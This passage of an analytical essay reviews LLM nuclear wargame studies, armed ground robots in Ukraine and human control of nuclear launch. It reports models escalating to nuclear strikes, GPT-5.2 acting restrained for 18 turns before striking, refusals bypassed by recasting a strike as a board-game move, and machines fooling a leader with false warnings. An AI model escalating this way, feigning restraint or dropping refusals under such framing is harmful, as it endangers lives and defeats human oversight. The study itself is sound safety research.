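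The discussions differed more clearly. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices, though it would presumably matter in a real cabinet. A machine side that argued as little as these models did could decide very quickly, but it might also have nobody to question a false warning of an enemy attack.

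### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games with no human players.

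Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what to do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side won the game if its lead grew large enough. Some games also had a deadline, at which the side with more territory won.

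Payne added accidents to the simulation. Whenever a side chose a nuclear warning or anything more violent, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace its choice with one that was one to three steps more violent. Only that side knew the change was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
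| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear strikes | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it at least threatened enemy cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it launched an all-out nuclear attack | 0% | 14%, by accident | 7%, by choice |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95 per cent of games. That figure is probably a little too high, because it counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. He mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If they came from three different games in which nobody later used one, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*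 gives about 75 per cent, close to the average of the three models' separate rates, and notes that other scientists had not yet reviewed the study. On any of these counts, most games included nuclear strikes.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. Their mildest choice was to return their forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all choices.

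Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. It was cautious when there was no deadline and lost every such game against another model, but it escalated to the level of nuclear strikes in every game with a deadline. In one of those games, a mining concession would go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", so it launched a limited one and won.

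The sample is small, however. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The change in its behaviour is better evidence than its wins that deadlines mattered, because its typical peak of violence rose from moving nuclear weapons forward in games without deadlines to threatening cities in games with them.

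### How the rules and wording encouraged escalation

Payne's rules rewarded violence. A side that conceded while its opponent attacked lost territory, and a side that struck on the last turn could win before anyone retaliated. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but the final score didn't count dead civilians or ruined cities. A real government that lost a mining concession would still have its capital, and would have much to lose by starting a nuclear war over the mine.

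In some scenarios, Payne's instructions came close to calling for nuclear use. One told both sides that the enemy might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched an all-out attack by turn four. Claude doubted the same warning because the intelligence had gaps, and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another scenario, Payne warned that backing down would cause allies to defect, which may partly explain why no model made concessions.

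Payne also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and fond of bravado, so when Gemini later wrote that its reputation for being unpredictable was a useful tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. He replies that every model played both leaders, and that the models behaved very differently when given the same text. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but it doesn't show that they would have been as violent with different instructions.

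Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from the effect of the rest of the wording, because he used deadlines only in certain scenarios. The mining scenario is the most informative, because GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon even though the scenario doesn't mention an enemy strike or a threat to the country's survival. But it also stated more plainly than any other scenario that the side with less territory would get nothing.

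Other researchers have run into the same problem with wording. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy-game benchmark in which models can race to build a bomb. The benchmark was meant to give the models the rules without advice, but the paper reports that the instructions for the 54 reported matches also included two tactical hints, one of which was to scout early with a drone. The researchers removed both hints after those matches.

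In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advise a country that could destroy its rival without any risk of retaliation. They see nine rounds of rising tension and make a decision only in the tenth and final round. This is a cleaner test of restraint than Payne's, because the models can't be holding back out of fear of the enemy's response. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the researchers presented it as a move in a board game. All nine then took part. The language of the question seems to matter too, since the rest of the study's title is a recommendation to ask in Japanese.

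If a model stops refusing when someone calls the decision a game, its refusal is weak protection, because a general could describe a real decision the same way. However, a model that drops a bomb in a board game may only be playing the game.

### From simulated decisions to real ones

In all of these experiments, the models played human governments or their advisers, protecting imaginary cities and citizens rather than their own computers. The results are therefore evidence of how models imitate human leaders, but only indirect evidence of how machines would pursue their own goals.

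The objection that simulated decisions have no real consequences also applies to the human players, which weakens it. No one died when Lamparth's experts recommended a strike. But the experts have bodies, families and careers, and many have probably felt afraid when imagining a nuclear war. Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may depend partly on such fear, which language models may lack. He also considers another explanation, that the taboo is weaker than it seems and people have never been under enough pressure to break it.

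Models are also replaced quickly, and the number of nuclear strikes one model launches doesn't reliably predict how many the next will. The version of Claude that Payne tested was nine months old when he published, and his other two models are no longer the newest either. In Rivera's games, GPT-3.5 launched nuclear attacks and GPT-4 never did, although the same company made both.

Some patterns of behavior may carry over from earlier models. Payne and a colleague had tested such models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with almost 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even when this put them at a disadvantage, and Claude was flexible. Payne sees a similar pattern in the nuclear games. However, the earlier cooperation of OpenAI's models offers little reassurance after GPT-5.2's conduct under a deadline.

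Researchers also don't know what causes the escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned it from books on international relations, which cover how conflicts grow more than how they end, but they haven't tested this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame they ran in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute, and call for research into the cause. Testing more kinds of decision would help. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

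Simulated crises are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it. Payne's models could build up an opponent's trust and then act far more violently than they had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini learned to dismiss its threats. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes that it said were strictly limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. Anyone who had tested the model for only 18 turns would have concluded that it was safe. This problem doesn't depend on the exact rules of the game, and it matters when deciding whether to trust a machine with weapons.

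### Whether a readiness to escalate helps in bargaining

A side that is willing to escalate may win concessions without a fight, but only if the other side is less willing. Suppose people and machines can each press a demand or back down, with these payoffs (people's first):

| | Machines press | Machines back down |
|---|---|---|
| **People press** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **People back down** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

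Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the machines think people will back down with probability q, pressing is worth 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) to them, and backing down is worth 0.5q + 0.2(1 − q). Pressing is better when q is above 25 per cent, or above 40 per cent if a clash would leave both sides with nothing.

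In Payne's games, opponents reduced their violence only 27 per cent of the time after a conditional threat ("if you do this, we will do that"), and 14 or 18 per cent of the time after a nuclear strike, depending on which of his two counts one uses. With the payoffs in the table, threats would be barely worthwhile, and nuclear strikes not at all. Even this overstates their value, because the opponents who reduced their violence never conceded anything. The models had a reason to keep escalating only because escalation gained them territory whether or not the opponent gave way.

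More aggression did not always lead to better results for individual models. Gemini was the most erratic model and the only one to choose all-out nuclear war, and it lost eight of its twelve games against other models. Claude did best overall. It usually did what it said when the stakes were low and often went further than it said once nuclear weapons were involved, but it never launched an all-out attack. GPT-5.2's steady restraint also failed when there was no deadline, because opponents learned they could attack it safely. A human government known never to retaliate would have the same problem with a hostile machine side.

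Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because people have less control over whether it is carried out. Having less control also makes it harder to stop after a mistake. If two sides take ten nuclear-level actions between them and each action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 65 per cent. In Payne's tournament, accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and they turned GPT-5.2's two most violent choices into all-out nuclear attacks.

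Two equally bold sides are especially dangerous to each other. When Claude Sonnet 4 played against a copy of itself, each found the other's threats credible. One copy chose several nuclear strikes in turn five, and the game ended by turn seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than warning that they were considering nuclear weapons. Copies of the same model may not get along when someone gives them opposing goals, although Payne's games don't test whether they would choose to be enemies.

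The human side may also rely on AI models in a crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up escalation, reinforce people's blind spots and give leaders more information than they can absorb. Leaders trying to work out whether China or a machine had attacked them would then have to read more reports in less time.

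## What armed ground robots have done in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to field evidence of robots fighting soldiers. Soldiers control nearly all of these robots remotely, using a video feed to decide where to drive and when to fire, so it is still a war between two human armies.

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) compares most of the robots to flatbed trolleys with caterpillar tracks. Both armies first used them to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, but Russia already had some armed with automatic grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024, according to *Без жодного піхотинця* (Focus, 2026).

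Ukraine turned to robots partly because it is short of soldiers. The analyst Andrew Perpetua estimated that the army lacked 100,000 trained infantry (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Moving near the front has also become very dangerous. In the "kill zone", aerial drones make it hard for ordinary vehicles to get through. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) puts the zone's depth at 10 to 20 km.

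### How a robot assault works

Aerial drones first find the enemy position and watch the route to it. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) explains that the team needs this second view from above because a ground robot's camera sits close to the ground. Robots full of explosives then drive up to the position and detonate. Others fire machine guns or grenade launchers at the trench or the windows, which makes it harder for the defenders to shoot at the approaching robots. FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using video from an onboard camera, attack anyone who runs.

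NC13, a company in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in armed ground robots, says that in a full assault it uses five or six explosive robots at once alongside armed ones. It also says that Russian soldiers have repeatedly mistaken such an attack for advancing infantry and abandoned their positions, according to TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*.

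The main reason to use ground robots as well as aerial drones is that ground robots can carry more weight. An FPV drone may carry only a kilogram or so of explosive, while the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026) gives typical loads of 200 to 300 kg for ground robots. The two also help each other. An officer quoted by Ukraine's Arms Monitor recalls an early assault in a forest, where trees hid the Russian position from the drones overhead. A ground robot exploded, destroying part of the fortifications and clearing the drones' view.

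Deccan Herald describes a more elaborate attack in late February 2026 on a school in Kupiansk where Russian soldiers were storing ammunition. The school had thick walls, and the Russians had hung nets over every window to keep FPV drones out. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach sent his robots at night in a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones. One robot fired rockets and drove the soldiers away from the windows. Two others exploded in or beside the building and set off the ammunition. Kopach says the school collapsed on at least nine soldiers, and an aerial drone killed the one who crawled out. The drivers and pilots were in a city far from the front.

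### The soldiers who surrendered to robots

In the summer of 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade was trying to take a Russian trench in Kharkiv region. Its infantry had stormed the trench twice and failed, with loss of life. The brigade then sent four ground robots, each carrying about 30 kg of explosives.

An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way. The first robot blew up the entrance, and the Russians took cover inside. The second drove up and stopped. The soldiers inside then held up a sheet of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Two of them walked to the Ukrainian lines. An aerial drone guided them there, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report*.

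Stopping the second robot achieved more than detonating it would have. The Russians expected to die if they stayed and to live if they gave up, and the operator could see their sign and wait. A robot in the bunker might not have feared the second explosion, so forcing a surrender this way may work only against people. Surprise probably helped too, since few soldiers had faced such an attack before.

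Video shows the attack and the surrender, so this is one of the better-documented cases. The account of the failed infantry assaults comes only from the brigade.

### Zelensky's announcement

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky's office announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, without infantry or losses (UNITED24 Media, 2026). Zelensky called it the first such capture of the war. Later that week, the brigade involved said the operation had taken place in the summer of 2025. Deccan Herald reports that Zelensky presented the capture in a polished video before meetings with European leaders, and that he hopes to sell Ukrainian systems abroad or trade them for weapons.

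Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* describes an earlier attack of this kind near Lyptsi, also in Kharkiv region, which the Institute for the Study of War reported in December 2024. Ukraine used dozens of unmanned systems, some with machine guns and others that laid or cleared mines, and destroyed the Russian positions. The 3rd Assault Brigade claims only that its assault was the first in the world in which robots took prisoners without infantry, which is easier to believe than Zelensky's broader claim.

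### The fight north of Dobropillya

In July 2026 five Russian soldiers got behind Ukrainian lines and hid in small buildings north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region. Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment attacked them with three aerial drones and two ground robots, each with a heavy machine gun. According to Gwara Media (2026), the regiment says it killed all five without using infantry.

In Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*, which draws on the Moscow Times, the regiment's drone commander says the Russians reported machine-gun fire over the radio without realising that robots were shooting at them. He says a drone hit one soldier who tried to shelter in a nearby building, and that all the ground robots returned to base.

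The Russian defence ministry gives a different account, claiming that Russian drones destroyed two Ukrainian robots armed with machine guns, according to The Public's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns* (2026). But the ministry places the robots near Orikhiv, in Zaporizhzhia region, so it may be describing another fight.

Five machines beat five soldiers here, apparently without losses. The result is still unsuitable for Lanchester's equations, because the five men were isolated behind enemy lines and the regiment chose which video to publish.

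Other reports of success have the same weakness. LB.ua's *Оператори NC13 показали як знищили штурмову групу росіян за допомогою НРК* (2026) reports that a machine-gun robot stopped six advancing Russians, and that the robot and FPV drones killed them all in about 20 minutes. The information comes from DevDroid, which makes the robot. DevDroid also claims that one of its robots helped kill about 20 Russians in a building near Kostiantynivka, but 24 Kanal's *Робот вместо штурмовой группы* says nobody can confirm that figure from the video alone. Manufacturers and army units have little reason to publish footage of their robots failing.

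### The attack with 28 robots

The largest reported robot assault failed. On 6 November 2026 several news outlets reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in Donetsk region. Defence24 reports that 18 of the robots carried two AT4 anti-tank grenade launchers each, two carried Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives. An AT4 can fire only once, so those 18 robots had 36 shots in total. Russian scouts spotted the robots, and Russian FPV and bomb-dropping drones stopped the attack.

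Nearly all of this comes from Russian sources. A pro-Russian blogger had circulated the footage by 1 November, and a Russian Telegram channel added the list of weapons on 5 November. A Ukrainian website, using Russian material, dated the fight to 28 October. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) states that no Ukrainian infantry took part, but Defence24 treats this as an open question. Russian channels had reason to exaggerate how many robots their side destroyed.

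Russian sources cited in Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* say the robots had no air cover and were exposed once spotted. If so, the attack lacked the aerial drones that had done much of the killing in the smaller, successful fights. During Operation Vivaldi, its offensive in the same area in September and October, the corps had also jammed Russian drones while its robots advanced. The defeat may therefore be stronger evidence against sending ground robots alone than against ground robots in general.

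*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) argues that the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine makes tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. Ukraine can replace its losses, but another 28 slow vehicles on the same route would meet the same drones. Sending more robots would help only if they were better protected or overwhelmed the drone pilots.

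In this battle, remote-controlled aircraft destroyed remote-controlled vehicles, so it was hardly a fight between robots and soldiers. People at war with machines could use the same kind of aircraft.

### What counts as a mission

The number of robot missions in Ukraine has grown more than tenfold in a year:

| Month | Missions | Units reporting missions | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 | 67 | 44 |
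| January 2026 | 7,511 | about 117 | about 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | about 230 | about 61 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 | not known | not known |
| October 2026 | 31,398 | not known | not known |

The more than 9,000 frontline missions that ground robots carried out in March were not all attacks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) called them "combat and logistical missions", and the ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) later listed the same total under "logistics and evacuation missions". Deccan Herald therefore can't be right that robots with explosives, machine guns or other weapons carried out all of them.

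Most missions deliver ammunition, water and food. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes the vast majority as simple supply runs. In September 2026 UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* put the number of assaults by robots with gun turrets in the dozens. NC13 alone had claimed more than 100 attacks by April, but it counted the destruction of shelters and command posts. Even if all those attacks had happened in the first three months of 2026, they would equal about 0.4 per cent of the 24,500 missions in that period.

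Some of the growth may also come from better record-keeping. Units report missions through DELTA, the army's battlefield software, which in December 2025 gained a tool for planning and verifying them. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 82 units joined within two weeks, and that a unit earns 70 to 120 points for evacuating one wounded person. Units can exchange points for equipment, so they have a good reason to record every trip.

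Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* reports that the number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230 over five months. If those months were January to May, as the table assumes, the average unit carried out no more missions in May than in January, so all the growth came from additional units. Some of these may have used robots before without reporting it. The number of missions more than doubled again by October, but it is unclear how much of that increase came from new units.

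### Production, cost and losses

Ukraine contracted more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Manufacturers worldwide shipped about that many humanoid robots in the first half of the year. Zelensky wanted at least 50,000 ground robots for 2026, according to Dnes.bg's *Украински робот взриви сграда, контролирана от руснаците*, which relays a Forbes report. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make ground robots, and Kabachynskyi notes that none did before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

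Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000 missions using ground robotic systems* (2026) reports that units had also spent about $42.5 million worth of points on ground robots by July. At an assumed average price of $15,000 per robot, this would have bought about 2,800 robots, and the 28 robots near Lyman would have cost about $420,000.

Figures for losses are much less reliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213. The smaller total covers the longer period, so the two must be counted differently. For example, one might include damaged robots, or several drone crews might claim the same robot. Both figures come from Ukraine, which may overstate Russian losses.

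A soldier in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade with the call sign "El Greco", quoted by Dnes.bg, estimates that the army eventually loses 75 to 80 per cent of its ground robots to FPV drones and very few to jamming.

### Who can afford to lose a robot

Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the summer 2025 assault, told Deccan Herald that "it is better to throw in metal than people." If the reports from Lyman are right, Ukraine lost 28 machines and no soldiers in one failed attack. Few human platoons would keep advancing after losing half their members, and the survivors might refuse to try again the next day. Ukraine had been ordering about 100 ground robots a day, so less than seven hours' worth of orders could replace all 28.

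A human side that fights with remote-controlled robots can benefit from this tolerance of losses as much as a machine side can, because its soldiers stay out of danger. It would lose this advantage if it ran out of robots and had to send infantry, whereas a machine side would have nobody more vulnerable to send.

Zinkevych claims that robots did up to 80 per cent of the supply work and 90 per cent of the evacuations during Operation Vivaldi, and in effect replaced about 6,000 infantrymen. 24 Kanal reports these figures without independent confirmation. Centrum.cz's *Běh, úkryt za stromem i kopanec nepomohly* (2026) reports that the official figures for the operation's territory and casualties, which all come from Ukraine, also lack independent confirmation.

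### How long a robot lasts

According to Deccan Herald, most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy finds and destroys them. This is better understood as the length of one trip, after which some robots come back to recharge. It can't be their average lifetime. Ukraine has several thousand ground robots, according to Noone. If it receives about 100 a day and has 3,000 in working order, they must last about a month on average, or about two months if only half of the contracted robots have arrived.

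This would also explain an apparent exception in *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026), which reports the claim that a single armed robot held a position for 45 days, "two days at a time". Presumably somebody charged and reloaded it between the two-day periods.

An armed ground robot can fight for much less time than it can wait. The Liut, a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun, can fight continuously for a little over two hours, according to *Ukrainian intelligence shows ground robot firing at Russian troops in Sumy Oblast* (Hubina, 2025).

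People last longer than robots in a bad position. Adevărul reported that a badly wounded Ukrainian soldier survived for more than a month in an occupied settlement before a robot fetched him in November 2025. A robot whose battery runs out on the first day can't do anything after that, although it needs no food and can remain there for years.

### Visibility and radio links

Ground robots are slower and easier to see than small aerial drones. The robot that rescued the wounded soldier took almost six hours to travel 64 km, an average of about 11 km/h. Ukraine's military intelligence says FPV drones can fly at up to 100 km/h. A munition from a drone hit the robot on its way back, but the robot's armoured capsule protected the soldier.

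A heavier robot can carry more armour, but it needs a bigger battery and is easier to find. Bad weather protects a robot without adding weight, as the snowstorm in Kupiansk did, but operators can't control when it comes.

Radio works less well on the ground than in the air because hills and trees block the signal. Ukrainian units get around this with relays, fibre-optic cables and Starlink, the satellite internet service. The Liut can operate up to 20 km away, but only about 10 km away on a digital radio link.

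Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink's rapid switching between frequencies had made the fight near Dobropillya possible. Starlink blocked Russia's terminals in February 2026, which ended the Russian military's use of the service and weakened its robots. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to jam Ukraine's terminals.

Robots' links may be vulnerable even though El Greco estimates that jamming destroys very few robots. Units choose routes and equipment to avoid jamming, and they may not send a robot at all if the signal is poor. If Russia found a cheap way to block Starlink, Ukraine could lose the use of many undamaged robots.

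### Taking ground and keeping it

After robots clear a trench, soldiers have to move in to hold it, or at least to change the robots' batteries. In the Kharkiv region village of Novoplatonivka, soldiers from Ukraine's 115th Mechanised Brigade searched the houses while an armed robot gave them covering fire, according to Jauns.lv's *kājnieku vietā kaujā dodas roboti* (2026). A tracked robot can fire at a house from the street, but it would struggle to climb the stairs or search under furniture.

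The 45-day claim suggests that robots can sometimes hold a position if someone can reach them every two days. Even then, they can guard the ground with their guns but can't dig a deeper trench, repair a damaged track or question a prisoner.

The Public reports that Ukraine hopes to replace up to 30 per cent of its personnel in the most dangerous parts of the front with robots by the end of 2026, which would still leave most of the people there. Deccan Herald, which reports on several of the most impressive robot attacks, still regards manpower as the most decisive factor in the war.

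### How much the robots decide for themselves

People steered the robots in all four of the main actions, though software helps them aim. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские бойцы провели штурм дронами и наземным роботом* describes the 33rd Assault Regiment's Droid TW 12.7 as a remote-controlled machine-gun robot with a ballistic computer and AI that helps to detect, lock on to and hit targets. An operator might only have to approve a target that the software has found, which would still leave the decision to attack with a person. It is unclear how often operators use the AI.

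24 Kanal writes that heavy drones have dropped ground robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, and that the robots then advance "autonomously" to their targets. "Autonomously" probably means at most that the robots drive themselves, and it may mean only that nobody is on board.

Aerial drones are further ahead than ground robots, and Noone reports that both sides increasingly use fully autonomous ones. Drones meet few obstacles in the air, but a ground robot has to tell a puddle from a flooded crater and a shadow from a trench. Even machines with the latest vision systems struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the two armies. Tollast expects Ukraine to solve the problem eventually and on a large scale.

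### What would change without operators

If ground robots needed no operators, cutting their radio links would no longer stop them. But this alone would save few robots if El Greco is right that FPV drones destroy most of them, because a robot that drives itself is just as slow and visible as one that a person drives.

Autonomy might have a much larger effect on the number of robots that could fight at once. Euromaidan Press quotes the journalist David Kirichenko saying that each robot mission still needs a large team, and the defence ministry lists trained operators among its needs. If a mission takes five people, 1,000 simultaneous missions take 5,000. Autonomous robots could all set out together, and a factory that doubled its output would double the attacking force without anyone training more drivers.

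Autonomous robots would also need to recognise a surrender. In the summer of 2025 a person saw the cardboard sign and held back the second explosion. If soldiers learned that robots kill people who give up, they would have no reason to stop fighting, and the robots would have to destroy many positions that soldiers could have been threatened into leaving.

Armed ground robots need a support crew even if they don't need an operator. In Ukraine, people charge the robots, load their guns, repair their tracks and bring them to the front. A machine side would need other robots or human helpers to do this work under fire. Robots that could find and attack a trench on their own might take it but lose it the next day because they couldn't change their batteries.

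## Who is allowed to fire, and how states are racing to arm machines

An army bought the machine guns on Ukraine's ground robots, mounted them and sent the robots to the front. A machine side would probably get most of its weapons from people too, as Čapek's Robots did, because arms factories would be slow to build and hard to hide. The machines' arsenal on the first day of a war would therefore depend mostly on which weapons people had let software control, and on how easily that software could bypass any remaining human approval.

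### Who can order a nuclear launch

A nuclear launch requires someone with the authority to order it, a way to verify the order, and crews to carry it out. In the United States, only the president can give the order. Officers confirm the president's identity and send an authenticated message to the crews, and at least two people must act together to launch a missile.

Requiring two people protects against a rogue officer, but the top usually has no such protection. Wellerstein (2020) notes that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the head of state alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. That person may also get little advice. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that in exercises and real missile alarms over about a decade, emergency notices often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes no adviser joined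 the call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

Deceiving a leader might therefore be easier for a machine side than seizing a missile. Software can't take the place of a submarine's crew, but the crew would obey a genuine order from a president fooled by a false warning. Having a person decide whether to fire gives little protection if everything that person knows about the supposed attack comes from compromised computers.

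Britain uses an unusually low-tech method to keep the decision to retaliate with people, even if the chain of command is gone. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

### What the nuclear states have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, and none by Israel or North Korea.

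| State | Date | Position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role", under strict oversight by the highest leaders |
| China | 2024 and 2025 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and ultimate human responsibility |
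| United Kingdom | 2022 | Human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| France | 2022, noted again in 2026 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons remain under human control |
| Pakistan | After a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports meaningful human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |
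| Israel | – | No listed statement; it doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | – | No listed statement; a 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command |

The North Korean law is the most worrying entry, though "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a computer.

The promises leave a lot open. Under a US definition from 2012, an operator is "in the loop" if the weapon needs them to select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" if they can only step in to stop it. A leader who has four minutes to choose from a list of options ranked by software would still count as in the loop. The nuclear states haven't agreed on these or any other definitions, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that even their national positions remain unclear.

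Outsiders also can't check whether a state keeps its promise. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a requirement for human approval may be a few lines of code, which a government could add before a visit and remove afterwards. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Kimball also reports that the nuclear states have held no sustained talks on how to implement human control.

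On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, as did Israel and North Korea. The vote seems to contradict the promises, but it is weak evidence that any of them plans to automate a launch, because the text covers more than human control. UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by calling total nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons, and governments that rely on those weapons have their own reasons to reject that.

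### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar didn't confirm the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

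Invented numbers show why his first reason was so good. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that night, the system would certainly detect one, and it gave a false alarm one night in a thousand. An alarm would then be real about 9 per cent of the time. Now suppose only one real attack in a hundred would start with a handful of missiles, while nine false alarms in ten would show a handful. The chance that an alarm showing a handful of missiles was real would then be about 0.1 per cent.

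A computer could do this calculation only if its designers had thought to include the size of the attack. Designers who hadn't allowed for sunlight on clouds might have missed that too. Petrov could take the size into account even though it wasn't in his instructions.

Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation, so he may not have prevented a nuclear war single-handedly, as is often said. He later said he had been only about half sure the warning was false, and another officer might have passed it on. The episode is good evidence that a person can catch a warning system's error, but it doesn't show how often people would.

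### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system, Perimeter, to allow retaliation if a real attack killed its leadership. It entered service in 1985, and most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and designers. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could send the launch order to the surviving missiles.

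By most accounts, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the last decision to people. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without a crew and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system still existed, but outsiders don't know how much of it is automatic today.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite this "dead hand" as a precedent for automated launch decisions, and think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The precedent is only partial because the system had a human crew, but it still shows how much of a launch a government will automate when it fears losing its ability to retaliate.

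Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders more cautious. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death can wait to see whether a warning is real instead of launching at once. The system did much less to deter the other side, because the Soviet government kept it secret.

### Whether AI leaves less time to decide

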